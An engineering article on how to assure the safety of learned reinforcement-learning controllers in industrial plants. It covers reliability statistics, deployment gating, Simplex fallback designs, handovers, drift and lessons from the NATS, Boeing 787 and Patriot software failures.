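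The method can also use evidence from an old version or another site, so retraining does not always restart the count. Suppose the cars have driven 69 million clean miles, and the developers release a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, it needs no further testing to support the same claim. If the assessor is 99% confident, the new version needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. That is more than the original 69 million because the assessor's strong belief about the goal applied only to the old version.

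Evidence from before a change also adds less confidence as it accumulates. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle has passed 200 test scenarios in new conditions. Adding up to 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises confidence from 84% to about 90%, where it levels off. For a retrained policy, the weak point is the comparison with the old version. Developers can replay logged data through both versions, but this can reveal differences only in situations the logs contain.

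A plant owner may care more about whether the next run will be free of failures than about the long-term failure rate. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate the worst-case probability that software will operate without failure in the future. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises work by Bishop and colleagues that links such predictions to staged deployment, in which exposure is small at first and grows as the software accumulates time running without failure. This suits a plant that already hands over control in steps.

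### Operating history under IEC 61508

Makers of conventional equipment often cite operating history as evidence of reliability. This is called a proven-in-use argument, and IEC 61508 allows it. The calculation is the same as in the 3/T rule, except that at 99% confidence the factor rises from 3 to 4.6, so a claim of 100,000 hours between failures needs 460,000 hours without a failure. A maker with 1,000 identical units in the field can accumulate those hours in under three weeks, but a policy trained for one distillation tower runs on a single unit and would need more than 50 years.

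Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, call IEC 61508's annex on statistics sparse and sometimes misleading, and Ladkin warns against simply putting numbers into its formulas. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest integrity level, though such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Proven-in-use arguments may become realistic for learned controllers if suppliers start selling one frozen policy for a standard machine, such as a chiller, and keep proper logs.

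### Proving properties of a small network

A test covers one input at a time, whereas a proof can cover every input in a range. Many networks consist of units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Take a toy policy with two such units that sets a valve opening from the level error e, in percent:

u = 40 + 2·max(0, e) − max(0, e − 5)

A program can bound u for every error between 0 and 10 by bounding each unit separately. The first term adds between 0 and 20, and the second subtracts between 0 and 5, so u must be between 35 and 60. The true range is 40 to 55, so this bound is safe but loose. Splitting the errors into 0–5 and 5–10 tightens it to 40–60, and the program can keep splitting until the bound is tight enough. This takes a lot of computation in a large network, because each unit can be on or off, and 50 units have up to 2⁵⁰ combinations. Proofs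 are therefore most practical for small networks with few inputs.

Such a proof can show that the valve never opens beyond 60%. Whether 60% is enough when the outlet is partly blocked depends on the plant, so proving that the level stays within limits also requires a model of the tower. Littlewood and Strigini made this objection to software proofs in general. A proof applies to a formal description, which may not match the real product and its surroundings. The proof itself can also contain errors. By 2011 they were disappointed that no one had collected figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

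A proof gives reason to think that a certain fault is absent altogether, while a clean record gives reason to think only that it occurs less than once in some number of hours. A proof can therefore raise the prior confidence θ and shorten the test that follows.

### Searching for failures, and DEPLOY-RL

Engineers can search for failures in a simulator instead of waiting for them to occur. A stress-testing program varies sensor noise, delays and faults, and concentrates on combinations that bring the policy close to failure. This finds failures much faster than replaying typical days. But the share of these tests that end in failure does not estimate the failure rate in operation, because the tests are chosen to be difficult.

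*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of search with a separate statistical check. The method returns one of three answers for a trained policy: deploy it, reject it, or abstain and leave a conventional controller in charge.

The owner first writes a "contract" that specifies which conditions the policy must handle and how often, here 70% normal operation and 30% stress. It also sets the largest acceptable share of failed scenarios at 5% and names the fallback controller. Each simulated run gets a score between 0 and 1 that falls with limit violations, bad outcomes in the worst cases and slow recovery. A run that scores below 0.8 fails. Violations make up only half of the penalty, so a run can break a limit and still pass.

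The search then starts from 50 runs. A statistical model estimates the score for untried conditions and the uncertainty of each estimate. The program picks its next run where the predicted score is near 0.8, the uncertainty is large, and the conditions are likely under the contract. It needed 152 runs on average, compared with 185 to 320 for the other search methods tested.

A small neural network, the certifier, turns the results into an estimated risk r for the policy. To correct for its mistakes, the researchers ran it on 500 other policies whose true status they had established with fresh scenarios drawn from the contract. A safe policy gets an error of 0, and an unsafe one gets 1 − r, which is large if the certifier underestimated the risk. They sort the 500 errors and take the 451st smallest, q, so that about 90% are no larger. The rule is then

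- deploy if r + q is at most 5%;
- reject if r is above 5%;
- abstain otherwise.

When r = 2%, the answer is to deploy if q = 1% and to abstain if q = 4%.

The guarantee is that a new policy has at most a 10% chance of being both unsafe and approved. If the method approved only half of all candidates, up to a fifth of the approved ones could be unsafe. If fewer than about one in ten policies in the calibration pool are unsafe, q is zero, and the guarantee holds simply because unsafe policies are rare. If more are unsafe, the rule can approve a policy only when the certifier has assigned enough of the unsafe ones a risk of 95% or higher.

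"Safe" is also a weak standard here, since it allows failure in one scenario in 20. A papermaking scenario lasts eight hours, so a plant that always ran under the contract's mix of conditions could have a failure every 160 hours on average.

The guarantee holds only if the new policy comes from the same source as the calibration policies. An engineer who trains 50 policies and submits the best one breaks this condition. The certifier must also stay fixed, and the scenarios used for calibration must be separate from those used in the search. Above all, the contract must describe the real plant, and the simulator must behave like that plant.

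All the experiments were simulations of either a papermaking process or the Tennessee Eastman process, a public benchmark modelled on a chemical plant. On average, 4.4% of the policies DEPLOY-RL approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best other method, and it gave a definite answer in 88.6% of cases. When the actual conditions differed from the contract by 30%, the share of unsafe approvals rose to 19.4%, well above the 10% bound. Regular recalibration brought it down to 9.2%. Jang and colleagues present the method as a gate before deployment and recommend combining it with shadow mode and checks of the simulator. It looks useful in that role, mainly because the owner has to write down the conditions and the method does not have to give a definite answer.

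### What each kind of evidence can support

One plant's own record can be enough to support a claim about production. Showing with 95% confidence that the mean time between failures is at least 5,000 hours takes 15,000 hours without a failure, or about 20 months of continuous running with an unchanged policy and accurate logs. Being wrong about this costs money, so an owner might reasonably accept lower confidence and start relying on the controller sooner. Simulation, stress testing and a method like DEPLOY-RL can help the owner decide whether the policy is good enough to try on the plant.

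A single plant's record cannot support the ordinary claim for a control system, which is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. That claim requires pooled hours from identical controllers, or strong prior confidence based on conventional limits around the policy. Alternatively, the owner can claim lower reliability and buy more protection. Four years without a dangerous failure support a claim of 0.75 dangerous failures a year. In the earlier pressure example, where an operator catches nine upsets in ten, the safety system could then fail no more than once in 7,500 demands, so it would have to meet SIL 3 instead of SIL 2.

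Operating experience cannot provide enough evidence for a safety claim. Showing that a learned trip has a failure probability below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 representative demands without a failure, and a well-run plant might have one real upset a year. A simulator could produce 3,000 upsets in a day or so, but the claim would then depend on how closely they resembled real ones, and there would be few real ones to compare them with.

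## What happens when a learned controller fails or is switched off?

A learned controller can fail despite testing and a clean record, so the plant needs a way to keep running without it. The safety system protects people by stopping the process, so a fallback controller or an operator has to take over instead. The same handover happens when nothing is broken, for example when engineers withdraw a policy for retraining or an operator switches it off.

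### From the fault to recovery

Suppose a policy sets the opening of the distillation tower's outlet valve once a minute, and the old PID level loop is its fallback. The policy runs on its own computer and sends each setting to the PLC, which can run several checks before moving the valve.

| Check | Example on the tower | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | The policy's computer adds 1 to a counter every second, and the PLC takes over if the count stands still for 5 seconds | The computer runs normally, but the policy's actions are wrong |
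| Fresh data | Every measurement carries a time stamp, and the PLC rejects any older than 10 seconds | A faulty transmitter sends a wrong level with a new time stamp |
| Output in range | The PLC rejects openings outside 20–80% and steps of more than 5 points | Many small steps in the wrong direction |
| Familiar state | Software compares the measurements with the training data | The state looks familiar, but the policy learned the wrong action for it |

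The first three checks need only a few lines of conventional code, but the last is much harder. The level transmitter at Texas City would have passed the freshness check because it kept sending new readings that were wrong.

The next step is deciding whether to hand over. A single missed heartbeat may only be a brief network delay, and waiting for more evidence avoids a needless handover. A level rising by 4 points a minute gains a third of a point during a 5-second wait, but 20 points during a 5-minute wait. If the policy only chooses setpoints, the PLC can hold the last ones while staff investigate. Held setpoints go out of date, so the PLC should return to standard setpoints after a fixed time. For example, a temperature target that the policy lowered for one expensive hour could spoil the product if it stayed in place all night.

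The transfer itself can upset the plant. Suppose the policy has been holding the level at 45% while the PID loop runs in the background with a setpoint of 50%. The loop's error stays at −5, so its integral term keeps falling until its output would fully close the valve. If the PLC then connected the loop to the valve, the valve would slam shut.

Engineers prevent this with bumpless transfer. The PLC sets the loop's setpoint to the current level, which makes the error zero, and resets the integral term so that the loop's output equals the current valve opening. If the valve is 46% open and the normal opening u₀ is 40%, the integral term has to start at 6. The PLC can then move the setpoint back to 50% over about 20 minutes. But if the policy failed by opening the valve much too far, a bumpless transfer starts from that bad position. In that case, the PLC should start from the last opening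 before the fault or let the fallback controller move the valve quickly.

Recovery ends with a decision about whether to return control to the policy. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes latched switches, which stay with the fallback until a specified release condition is met, from unlatched ones, which return control as soon as the plant is back in a safe region. An unlatched switch can alternate repeatedly between the policy and the fallback if the plant stays near the boundary of that region. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by returning control only if the safety margin would last a minimum time at its present rate of change. For example, a level 10 points below its limit and rising 2 points a minute would reach the limit in 5 minutes,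 so a rule requiring 10 minutes would keep the fallback in control.

This rule works when the state of the plant triggered the handover. After a computer crash or a sensor fault, a steady plant is no evidence that the fault is gone, so it is safer for a person to release the switch.

### Taking over while recovery is still possible

A policy can pass the simple checks and still bring the plant to a state from which the fallback controller can't return it to safe operation. The Simplex architecture is designed to prevent this. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as a 20-year-old design for process control that needs high assurance. The architecture combines an advanced controller that no one has proved safe, a simple trusted controller, and a decision module that switches between them.

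The trusted controller only has to keep the plant safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that it need not provide functionality equivalent to the learned controller's, so it can be a good fallback even if it wastes steam.

The decision module has to switch while the fallback can still cope. Let A be the set of allowed states, in which every measurement is within its limits. Let φ(t; x) be the state the plant reaches after running under the fallback controller for a time t, starting from state x. Hobbs and colleagues' condition for a recoverable state then gives the set

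R = { x : φ(t; x) is in A for all t ≥ 0 }

A state is recoverable if the fallback could take over from it without ever breaking a limit. The decision module accepts the policy's next action only if the plant will stay within its limits during the next control period and end it in a recoverable state. Damare and colleagues prove that a plant that starts in a recoverable state then stays safe whatever the policy does, provided the model of the plant is correct.

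On the tower, suppose the level must stay below 80%. The valve opens gradually, so the fallback controller can slow a rising level by only 0.5 points a minute, each minute. A level rising at r points a minute will climb another r²/(2 × 0.5) = r² points before it stops. The state is therefore recoverable if

level + r² ≤ 80

The fallback can take over safely at any level up to 76% when the level is rising by 2 points a minute, but only up to 64% when it is rising by 4 points a minute.

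The time between checks makes the limit stricter. Suppose checks are a minute apart, and in that minute the policy could speed up the rise from 4 to 4.5 points a minute. The level would climb 4.25 points before the next check and another 20.25 under the fallback, so the fallback has to take over by 55.5%. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the common general method, which shrinks the recoverable region by a margin based on how much the state can change in one time step. The drawback is that, between 55.5% and 64%, the fallback takes over even when the policy's next action would have been harmless.

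One system of this general kind is in service on F-16 fighters. In May 2016, according to Hobbs and colleagues, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn and the aircraft went into a dive. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the unverified controller here. Aircraft also have a standard recovery manoeuvre, whereas in a plant, cutting the feed to one process unit may upset the units around it.

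There is less evidence for learned controllers. Damare and colleagues tested a neural network that controlled voltage in a microgrid, a small local power network. Its fallback was a droop controller, a type of proportional controller that power engineers have long used. In a detailed real-time simulation, the design kept the microgrid safe even when the researchers attacked the neural network.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested their approach on a physical robot that had to stay within a metre of its path. They used several versions of the fallback controller because each can recover from some states that the others can't. The decision module took at most 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the control period. But its model of the robot had only two state variables, the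 sideways error and the heading error.

A process unit may have dozens of variables, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that methods for calculating the whole recoverable region do not generally scale to such systems. These methods may also produce a region far smaller than the true one. The alternative is to simulate the fallback from the current state at every check. The simulation can stop once the plant reaches a small region that engineers already know to be safe. Slow processes leave plenty of computing time for this, but they also need longer forecasts, which are less accurate. A recoverable region calculated with a flawed simulator, like the one at Darmstadt, could be badly wrong.

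The location of the fallback matters too. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the policy, fallback and decision module all run on one computer, a crash stops all of them. On the tower, the fallback and the switch would be better in the PLC.

Some designs correct or mix the commands instead of switching. A safety filter makes the smallest change to the policy's action that keeps the plant within limits. Jäger and colleagues note that near a limit this correction can turn on and off rapidly, which wears out valves and motors. Blending computes a weighted average,

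u = (1 − σ) · u(policy) + σ · u(fallback)

where σ rises from 0 to 1 as the plant approaches a limit. The valve signal then changes more smoothly, but two sensible commands can have a bad average. If one controller steers a robot left around a post and the other steers it right, the average goes straight into the post.

### The cost of handing over too often

The decision module hands over to the fallback too late if it overestimates the recoverable region, and needlessly if it underestimates it. Needless handovers add risk because in any handover the switch may stick, the fallback may start from a bad valve position, or an operator may misread the situation.

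Suppose a plant has 24 handovers a year, and each one fails with a probability of 0.001. The chance of at least one failed handover in a year is

1 − 0.999²⁴ = 0.024, or about 2.4%

A better policy lowers this figure only if it causes fewer handovers, because how well it controls the plant between them has no effect. The best rate a plant may claim for ordinary control is 0.088 dangerous failures a year. If every failed handover were dangerous, failed handovers alone would equal more than a quarter of that rate.

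The 0.001 is also hard to establish. A plant would need about 3,000 handovers without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 fails, which would take 125 years at two a month. Plants can collect evidence faster by switching the policy off on purpose. The building trials by Luo and colleagues, which alternated controllers daily for three months, involved about 90 planned handovers at each site. However, a handover in calm conditions doesn't test the transfer during an upset, when it is most likely to fail.

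Making the monitor less sensitive might not reduce failures overall. Suppose only 2 of the 24 handovers each year are necessary. Removing the other 22 would prevent 0.022 failed handovers a year. But if the less sensitive monitor missed 1.1% of the necessary handovers, it would add 0.022 missed handovers a year and cancel the gain. With only two necessary handovers a year, no one could measure a miss rate that small. An owner would therefore have good reason to keep the more sensitive monitor and spend money on making the handover reliable.

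Needless handovers also reduce production. If each of the 22 lasted eight hours, the policy would be off for 176 hours, or 2% of the year. This hardly matters if the fallback performs nearly as well as the policy. It would matter more at Yokkaichi, where the alternative is an operator adjusting two valves by hand. How quickly people can take over depends on how well they have been following the process.

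### Handing over when the policy is on unfamiliar ground

The hardest check in the table is detecting unfamiliar states. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a way to do this for distribution networks, the local grids that deliver electricity to homes and businesses. The policy controls generators, batteries, voltage equipment and transformers. During training, several other neural networks, called critics, learn to predict the total future reward of an action. Their predictions tend to differ more in unfamiliar situations than in those that were common in training, so Zhang uses the size of the difference as an uncertainty score.

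At each step, the software calculates the score e for the policy's proposed action and compares it with a threshold τ:

- if e is below τ, the policy's action goes ahead;
- if e is τ or higher, a conventional optimiser chooses the action.

The optimiser uses a model of the network to find the cheapest action that stays within the limits in the current step. To set τ, Zhang collects test states in which the policy does much worse than a reference controller and sorts their scores. With a miss tolerance of 10%, τ is the score that a tenth of these bad states fall below, so about one bad state in ten would go undetected.

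Zhang tested the rule in simulation on a network adapted from a European benchmark with 907 connection points.

| Miss tolerance | Test episodes that used the fallback | Excess constraint cost removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

Constraint cost measures how far voltages and equipment loads exceed their limits, and the excess is the amount above the reference controller's constraint cost. The score clearly helps choose when to hand over, since using the fallback at random in the same share of episodes would remove only about 76% and 62% of the excess. But a policy that hands over control in most episodes contributes little. The test episodes probably contained far more unusual conditions than a normal year, so the fallback share should be lower in practice.

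The extra handovers at the stricter setting also bring less benefit. Raising handovers from 61.5% to 75.8% of episodes removes another 6 points of the excess, less than a third as much per handover as the first 61.5%.

False alarms are a separate problem. In another test, Zhang set the threshold to catch 95% of unusual episodes, and the best version also flagged 5.8% of ordinary ones. If each episode is one day, that is about 21 false alarms a year. Simpler detectors, which measure how far a state is from the training data, flagged about 5.9%. The critics were better at recognising which unusual episodes were harmful. Their score had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the policy's loss of reward, while the simpler detectors' scores had slightly negative correlations. This is useful because an unfamiliar state can be safe, and handing over control there has drawbacks.

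Some of the simulated problems were false sensor readings. Disagreement among the critics can reveal these, but a fallback that uses the same false readings may choose a bad action too.

### Why copies of one network give little redundancy

The usual protection against equipment failure is a second unit. If two units are each unavailable 1% of the time and fail independently, both are unavailable 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time. If a share β of each unit's failures has a common cause that disables both, the figure is approximately

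β × 0.01 + ((1 − β) × 0.01)²

| Share of failures in common | Both units unavailable | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| One tenth | 0.11% | 9.5 |
| All | 1% | 87.6 |

If the two units share a tenth of their failures, the second unit's benefit is about ten times smaller than it would be if failures were independent. A third identical unit would save less than another hour a year, because nearly all the remaining downtime comes from shared failures. Reducing the shared causes helps much more than adding units.

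Two copies of one policy share any mistake in what the policy learned, so they belong in the last row for such mistakes. A second network trained from a different random start has different weights, but both networks learn the errors of the simulator they trained in.

A conventional fallback shares much less with the policy, because an engineer designed it without the training data. It may still use the same level transmitter, valve, network and power supply. Before counting it as a second unit, the owner should list these shared parts and work out how often each fails.

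### The flight plan that stopped both systems

A conventional computer system failed in this way on 28 August 2023, when the software that processes flight plans for UK air traffic control stopped working and so did its backup. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains why.

The cause was a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software had to find the points where the route entered and left UK airspace. It identified the exit point as DVL, the code for Deauville in France. But the airline's original plan also contained a second DVL, Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore calculated that the flight would leave UK airspace long before entering it. It treated this as a critical error and shut itself down, as designed, to avoid passing corrupt data to controllers.

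The backup took over at once, received the same plan, hit the same error and shut down too. Both systems were down about 20 seconds after the plan first arrived. They were in separate rooms, with separate power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. The backup was mainly meant to cover hardware failures, and it would probably have handled those well.

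Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, which cut capacity from about 800 plans an hour to 60. The system held four hours of processed data, which gave the engineers some time. But whenever they reconnected the software, the message queue resent the same plan and the software stopped again. The on-call engineer took an hour and a half to reach the site, and the team did not contact the software's supplier until more than four hours after the failure. The supplier's engineers found a solution within about half an hour, by their own estimate. Automatic processing resumed after nearly six hours.

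The manual fallback kept flying safe, and the review found no reported safety incidents that resulted directly from the failure. But the fallback could not keep traffic moving. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the total cost was probably £75 million to £100 million. Expanding the fallback would also have been expensive. The air traffic company estimated that it would need about 200 more staff to reach 80% of the automatic system's capacity.

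The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans without this situation arising. By the rule of three, that record supports a failure rate below one in 5 million plans. At 800 plans an hour, 5 million plans take only 6,250 hours, or less than nine months of continuous busy operation. Even this bound is too optimistic, because the supplier substantially rewrote the software in 2021. In tests in June 2024, the air traffic company found that the 2018 version would have sent the problem plan to staff and carried on working. The rewrite had left out the check that did this.

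The Civil Aviation Authority's review panel concluded that the design should have done more to isolate data that could stop the system, for example by quarantining such data. A plant could apply the same idea by recording the measurements that preceded a policy's failure and keeping the policy off while similar conditions last. Restarting the policy or starting a copy in those conditions would probably repeat the failure.

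### Learned controllers as backups

A learned controller can also be the backup for a conventional one. *Resilience via Blackbox Self-Piloting Plants* (Barbeau, Garcia-Alfaro and colleagues, 2022) considers plants whose main controller is at a remote site. A cyberattack on the connection may force the plant to disconnect. The paper proposes a local neural network that watches the measurements and commands passing between the plant and the remote controller, learns to imitate that controller, and takes over when the connection is cut.

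The test used a simulated pair of water tanks. The remote controller turned a pump off when the upper tank was 90% full and on again when it fell below 30%. The network predicted every five seconds whether the pump should be on. An engineer could program the controller's rule in a few lines, so the test gives little evidence on whether a learned backup is worth having. The case for one would be stronger if the controller were complicated and its supplier kept its workings secret.

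A network that imitates a controller can also fail despite a high accuracy score. If it is right 99% of the time and decides every five seconds, it still gives about seven wrong commands an hour. A badly timed one could take the water to a level that the original controller never allowed, for which the training data contains no examples.

If the remote controller uses predictive control, a simpler alternative is for it to send its planned future moves with each command. The plant can store these moves and carry them out if the connection fails. Barbeau and colleagues point out that this works only until the plan runs out, whereas their network could in principle run indefinitely. For a short outage, the stored plan is probably the better choice, because the original controller calculated it.

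A learned backup is easier to justify when something else checks its actions. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup's safety with checks while the system runs, so a neural network can serve as the backup. In one of the paper's case studies, these checks guaranteed that neural networks would prevent collisions in groups of F-16s, even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. The checks have to finish in time. According to Jäger and colleagues, designs that verify commands this way revert to a stored safe sequence if a check takes too long.

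## Can a learned controller run unattended for months or years?

A fallback controller can keep a plant running after a policy fails, but someone still has to find out about the failure and decide what to do. That person may be asleep or many kilometres away. Ships have run with unstaffed engine rooms since at least the early 1970s, and some metros run trains with no staff on board. The rules for these ships and metros show what regulators expect of unattended machinery.

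### Empty engine rooms and driverless trains

The UN's shipping agency, the IMO, set out early guidance in its *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/411* (2020) contains the current rules for passenger ships on domestic voyages in the EU. A ship with an unattended engine room must be as safe as one with engineers present, including when it is manoeuvring. The flag state considers each ship individually, and every ship needs documentary evidence that it is fit to run with its engine room unattended.

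Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, applies a similar test to driverless passenger trains. Its *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024) requires the automatic system as a whole to be at least as safe as one with human drivers and signallers. At the highest grade of automation, equipment does everything a driver would do, and control-centre staff may help handle emergencies.

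| Demand | Ship's engine room | Driverless metro | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-monitoring | Alarms on all important pressures, temperatures and levels | Trains report safety-critical faults automatically | Easy for crashes and missing data, hard for wrong actions |
| Alarms that reach a person | Connected to an engineer's cabin, with a further alarm if no one responds in time | Alarm and camera picture appear on the controller's screen | Existing plant alarms can do this |
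| Standby equipment | A second generator starts and connects itself | "Limp home" mode, remote driving or a recovery train | Needs a conventional fallback, since a copy shares the policy's mistakes |
| Safe state | The faulty part shuts down, but propulsion stops only to prevent serious damage | The train stops, or leaves service at the next opportunity | Depends on whether the plant can stop |
| Remote supervision | The bridge controls the engine, and local control must work if automation fails | Staff must authorise a restart after certain stops | Needs a supervisor who can judge the policy's actions |

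Self-monitoring is the hardest of these demands for a learned controller to meet. An engine that loses oil pressure sets off an alarm, but a policy can waste steam for months without setting one off, because every measurement stays within limits. Where bilge pumps start automatically, the ship rules require a way to show that a pump is running more often than expected, which may point to a leak even though the water level is normal. A plant could similarly track how often its limiter corrects the policy and raise an alarm when corrections become more frequent.

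Before a train stopped by an obstacle detector can restart, the metro rules require an authorised person to record the suspected cause, how it was resolved, and that it is safe to continue. If automatic running has stopped for more than 24 hours, a train without passengers must first travel the whole line to check that it is clear. The equivalent for a policy that has been off for a week would be a period in shadow mode before it regains control.

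In both cases, "unattended" means that no one is beside the machine, but someone is still responsible and within reach. The unattended periods are also short. A reader's comment under Marine Insight's *What Are the Essential Requirements for Unattended Machinery Space (UMS) Ship* quotes a rule from DNV, which certifies ships, requiring enough automation for 24 hours of unattended running. This is a weak source, but the figure fits the word "periodically" in the regulations, which also require regular inspections and routine tests. Neither set of rules is a precedent for leaving a controller unattended for a year.

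New unattended systems also start with people on board. Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026) reports 49 fully automatic train runs, each with a safety driver, totalling 9 hours and 45 minutes. Even if none had failed, the runs would be enough to support a mean time between failures of only 3¼ hours, by the rule of three.

### When the plant changes and the policy does not

Over months, heat exchangers foul, valves wear and sensors drift. Each change moves the plant away from the conditions the policy was trained in.

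A learned policy can settle away from its target as equipment fouls. Suppose a policy holds a tower's temperature on target with the steam valve 40% open. Fouling then reduces heat transfer by a fifth, so the valve must be 50% open. If the policy opens the valve by 2 percentage points for every degree below target, the temperature settles 5°C too low. The integral term of a PID loop would remove this error. A policy does so only if developers give it something similar, such as the accumulated error as an extra input. Developers can also let the policy choose setpoints and leave the correction to the PID loops underneath.

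Sensor drift is harder to notice. If a level transmitter reads half a percentage point lower each month, a controller that keeps the reading at 50% will be holding the true level at 56% after a year. A PID loop would have the same error. Because the reading looks normal, detecting the drift requires other evidence, such as a second transmitter or a comparison of the flows in and out.

Software can look for drift by comparing recent measurements with the training data. One common measure, the population stability index, sorts the measurements into ranges and calculates

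PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

If half of the feed temperatures in training were below 20°C and 80% are now, the index is 0.3 × ln(1.6) + (−0.3) × ln(0.4), or about 0.42. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is a large shift. But the index would be close to zero for the drifting level transmitter, since the controller keeps that reading at its usual value. The index also misses new combinations of familiar values when it is applied to one measurement at a time.

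Many changes happen suddenly. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes learned controllers in factories that make polymer parts for cars. Equipment or process changes triggered 68% of retraining in these factories, and declining performance triggered the other 32%. A new batch of raw material changes the process at once, and so does replacing a tool that has worn slowly for months. Staff usually know about a tool change or a new valve in advance, so they can switch the policy to advisory mode beforehand instead of waiting for a drift detector to detect the change.

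Short training runs can leave a policy unprepared for slow changes in the plant. Simulated runs, called episodes, often last hours or days, after which the simulator resets the plant. An impurity that builds up by 0.1 points a day would hardly show in a one-day episode, so training would hardly reward the policy for removing it. In a year without a reset, the impurity would rise by about 36 points. Policies with an internal memory carry an additional risk, because training never uses that memory for longer than one episode. Developers can check for both problems by simulating a year without resets, provided the simulator includes the slow effects.

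### Software that passes short tests and fails with age

Conventional software can also fail because it has been running for too long. In 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to switch off the electrical power of every Boeing 787 at least every 120 days. According to its directive in the Federal Register (2015), a counter in each generator control unit overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which puts the unit into a failsafe mode. Laboratory testing had revealed the fault. If an airline had switched on all four main units at the same time, they would also shut down together, and the aircraft would lose all AC power. The FAA warned that the crew could then lose control of the aircraft.

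The directive doesn't give the counter's size, but the interval fits a common design. A signed 32-bit counter overflows at 2³¹, so one that counts hundredths of a second lasts

2³¹ / 100 = 21,474,836 seconds, or 248.6 days

Having four units gave no protection because they shared the same fault and starting time. Starting them on different days would have separated the failures. The 120-day limit left a sensible margin, since an airline that missed one reset would still have reached only 240 days. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) later required airlines to install new software instead of doing the resets.

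Similar faults have appeared since. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) requires operators to cycle the 787's power regularly because the aircraft may stop monitoring for stale data after 51 days of continuous power. In a plant, a fault like this could disable the check that rejects old measurements, and the policy would keep acting on them. FlightGlobal reports that some Airbus A350s lost communication between avionics equipment in service, and operators then had to reset the power at least once every 149 hours.

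The Patriot missile defence system had a timing error that grew gradually. Its clock counted tenths of a second, which the computer converted into seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer kept only 24 bits, so each tick lost about a ten-millionth of a second. The radar used the time to calculate where to look next for an incoming missile, so the error moved its search area away from the target. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, gives the size of the error.

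| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After running for about 20 hours, the Patriot missile system's radar would look in the wrong place for its target. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for more than 100 hours when it failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans.

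The Army had known about the error for two weeks. Israeli users had recorded a 20% shift after 8 hours, and Army officials had corrected the software by 16 February. The officials assumed that other users did not run the system for 8 hours at a time, because its designers had expected it to stay in one place for only a few hours. On 21 February, they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. A restart, which takes 60 to 90 seconds, would have cleared the error.

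A learned controller depends on similar ordinary software, including clocks, data links and logs that can fill a disk. A 35-day trial like the one at Yokkaichi could reveal a fault that appears after 100 or 149 hours, but not one that appears after 51 or 248 days. Engineers can find some of these faults sooner by testing with counters set close to their limits. They can also restart the policy's computer about once a month while the fallback controls the plant. Redundant computers should restart at different times, and the instructions should state the maximum running time in hours.

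The hardware and services that a policy depends on may not last as long as the policy runs. A computer may need replacing in the middle of a four-year run, and a cloud provider may withdraw a service. An expired security certificate can cut off a data link at the same minute in every plant that uses it. Moving a frozen policy to a new processor can change its outputs slightly, because processors may round numbers differently. Engineers should replay logged data on the new computer and compare the actions before the policy takes control again.

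### Freeze, retrain or keep learning

If the owner freezes the policy, the controller stays the same, so every trouble-free hour adds to the evidence that it is reliable. Freezing works best when the simulator included the changes the plant will go through, such as different levels of fouling. The policy at Yokkaichi worked through the changing seasons, but a frozen policy cannot adjust to a new pump or an unforeseen feedstock.

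Retraining at planned shutdowns gives engineers time for review, but the latest data come from the plant at its dirtiest, and it restarts clean and perhaps with new equipment. A policy retrained on the old data could be wrong from the first day. It would be safer to start up under conventional control, collect data from the clean plant, and then use them to retrain or at least test the policy. Shutdowns may also be four years apart, so this approach cannot deal with faster changes.

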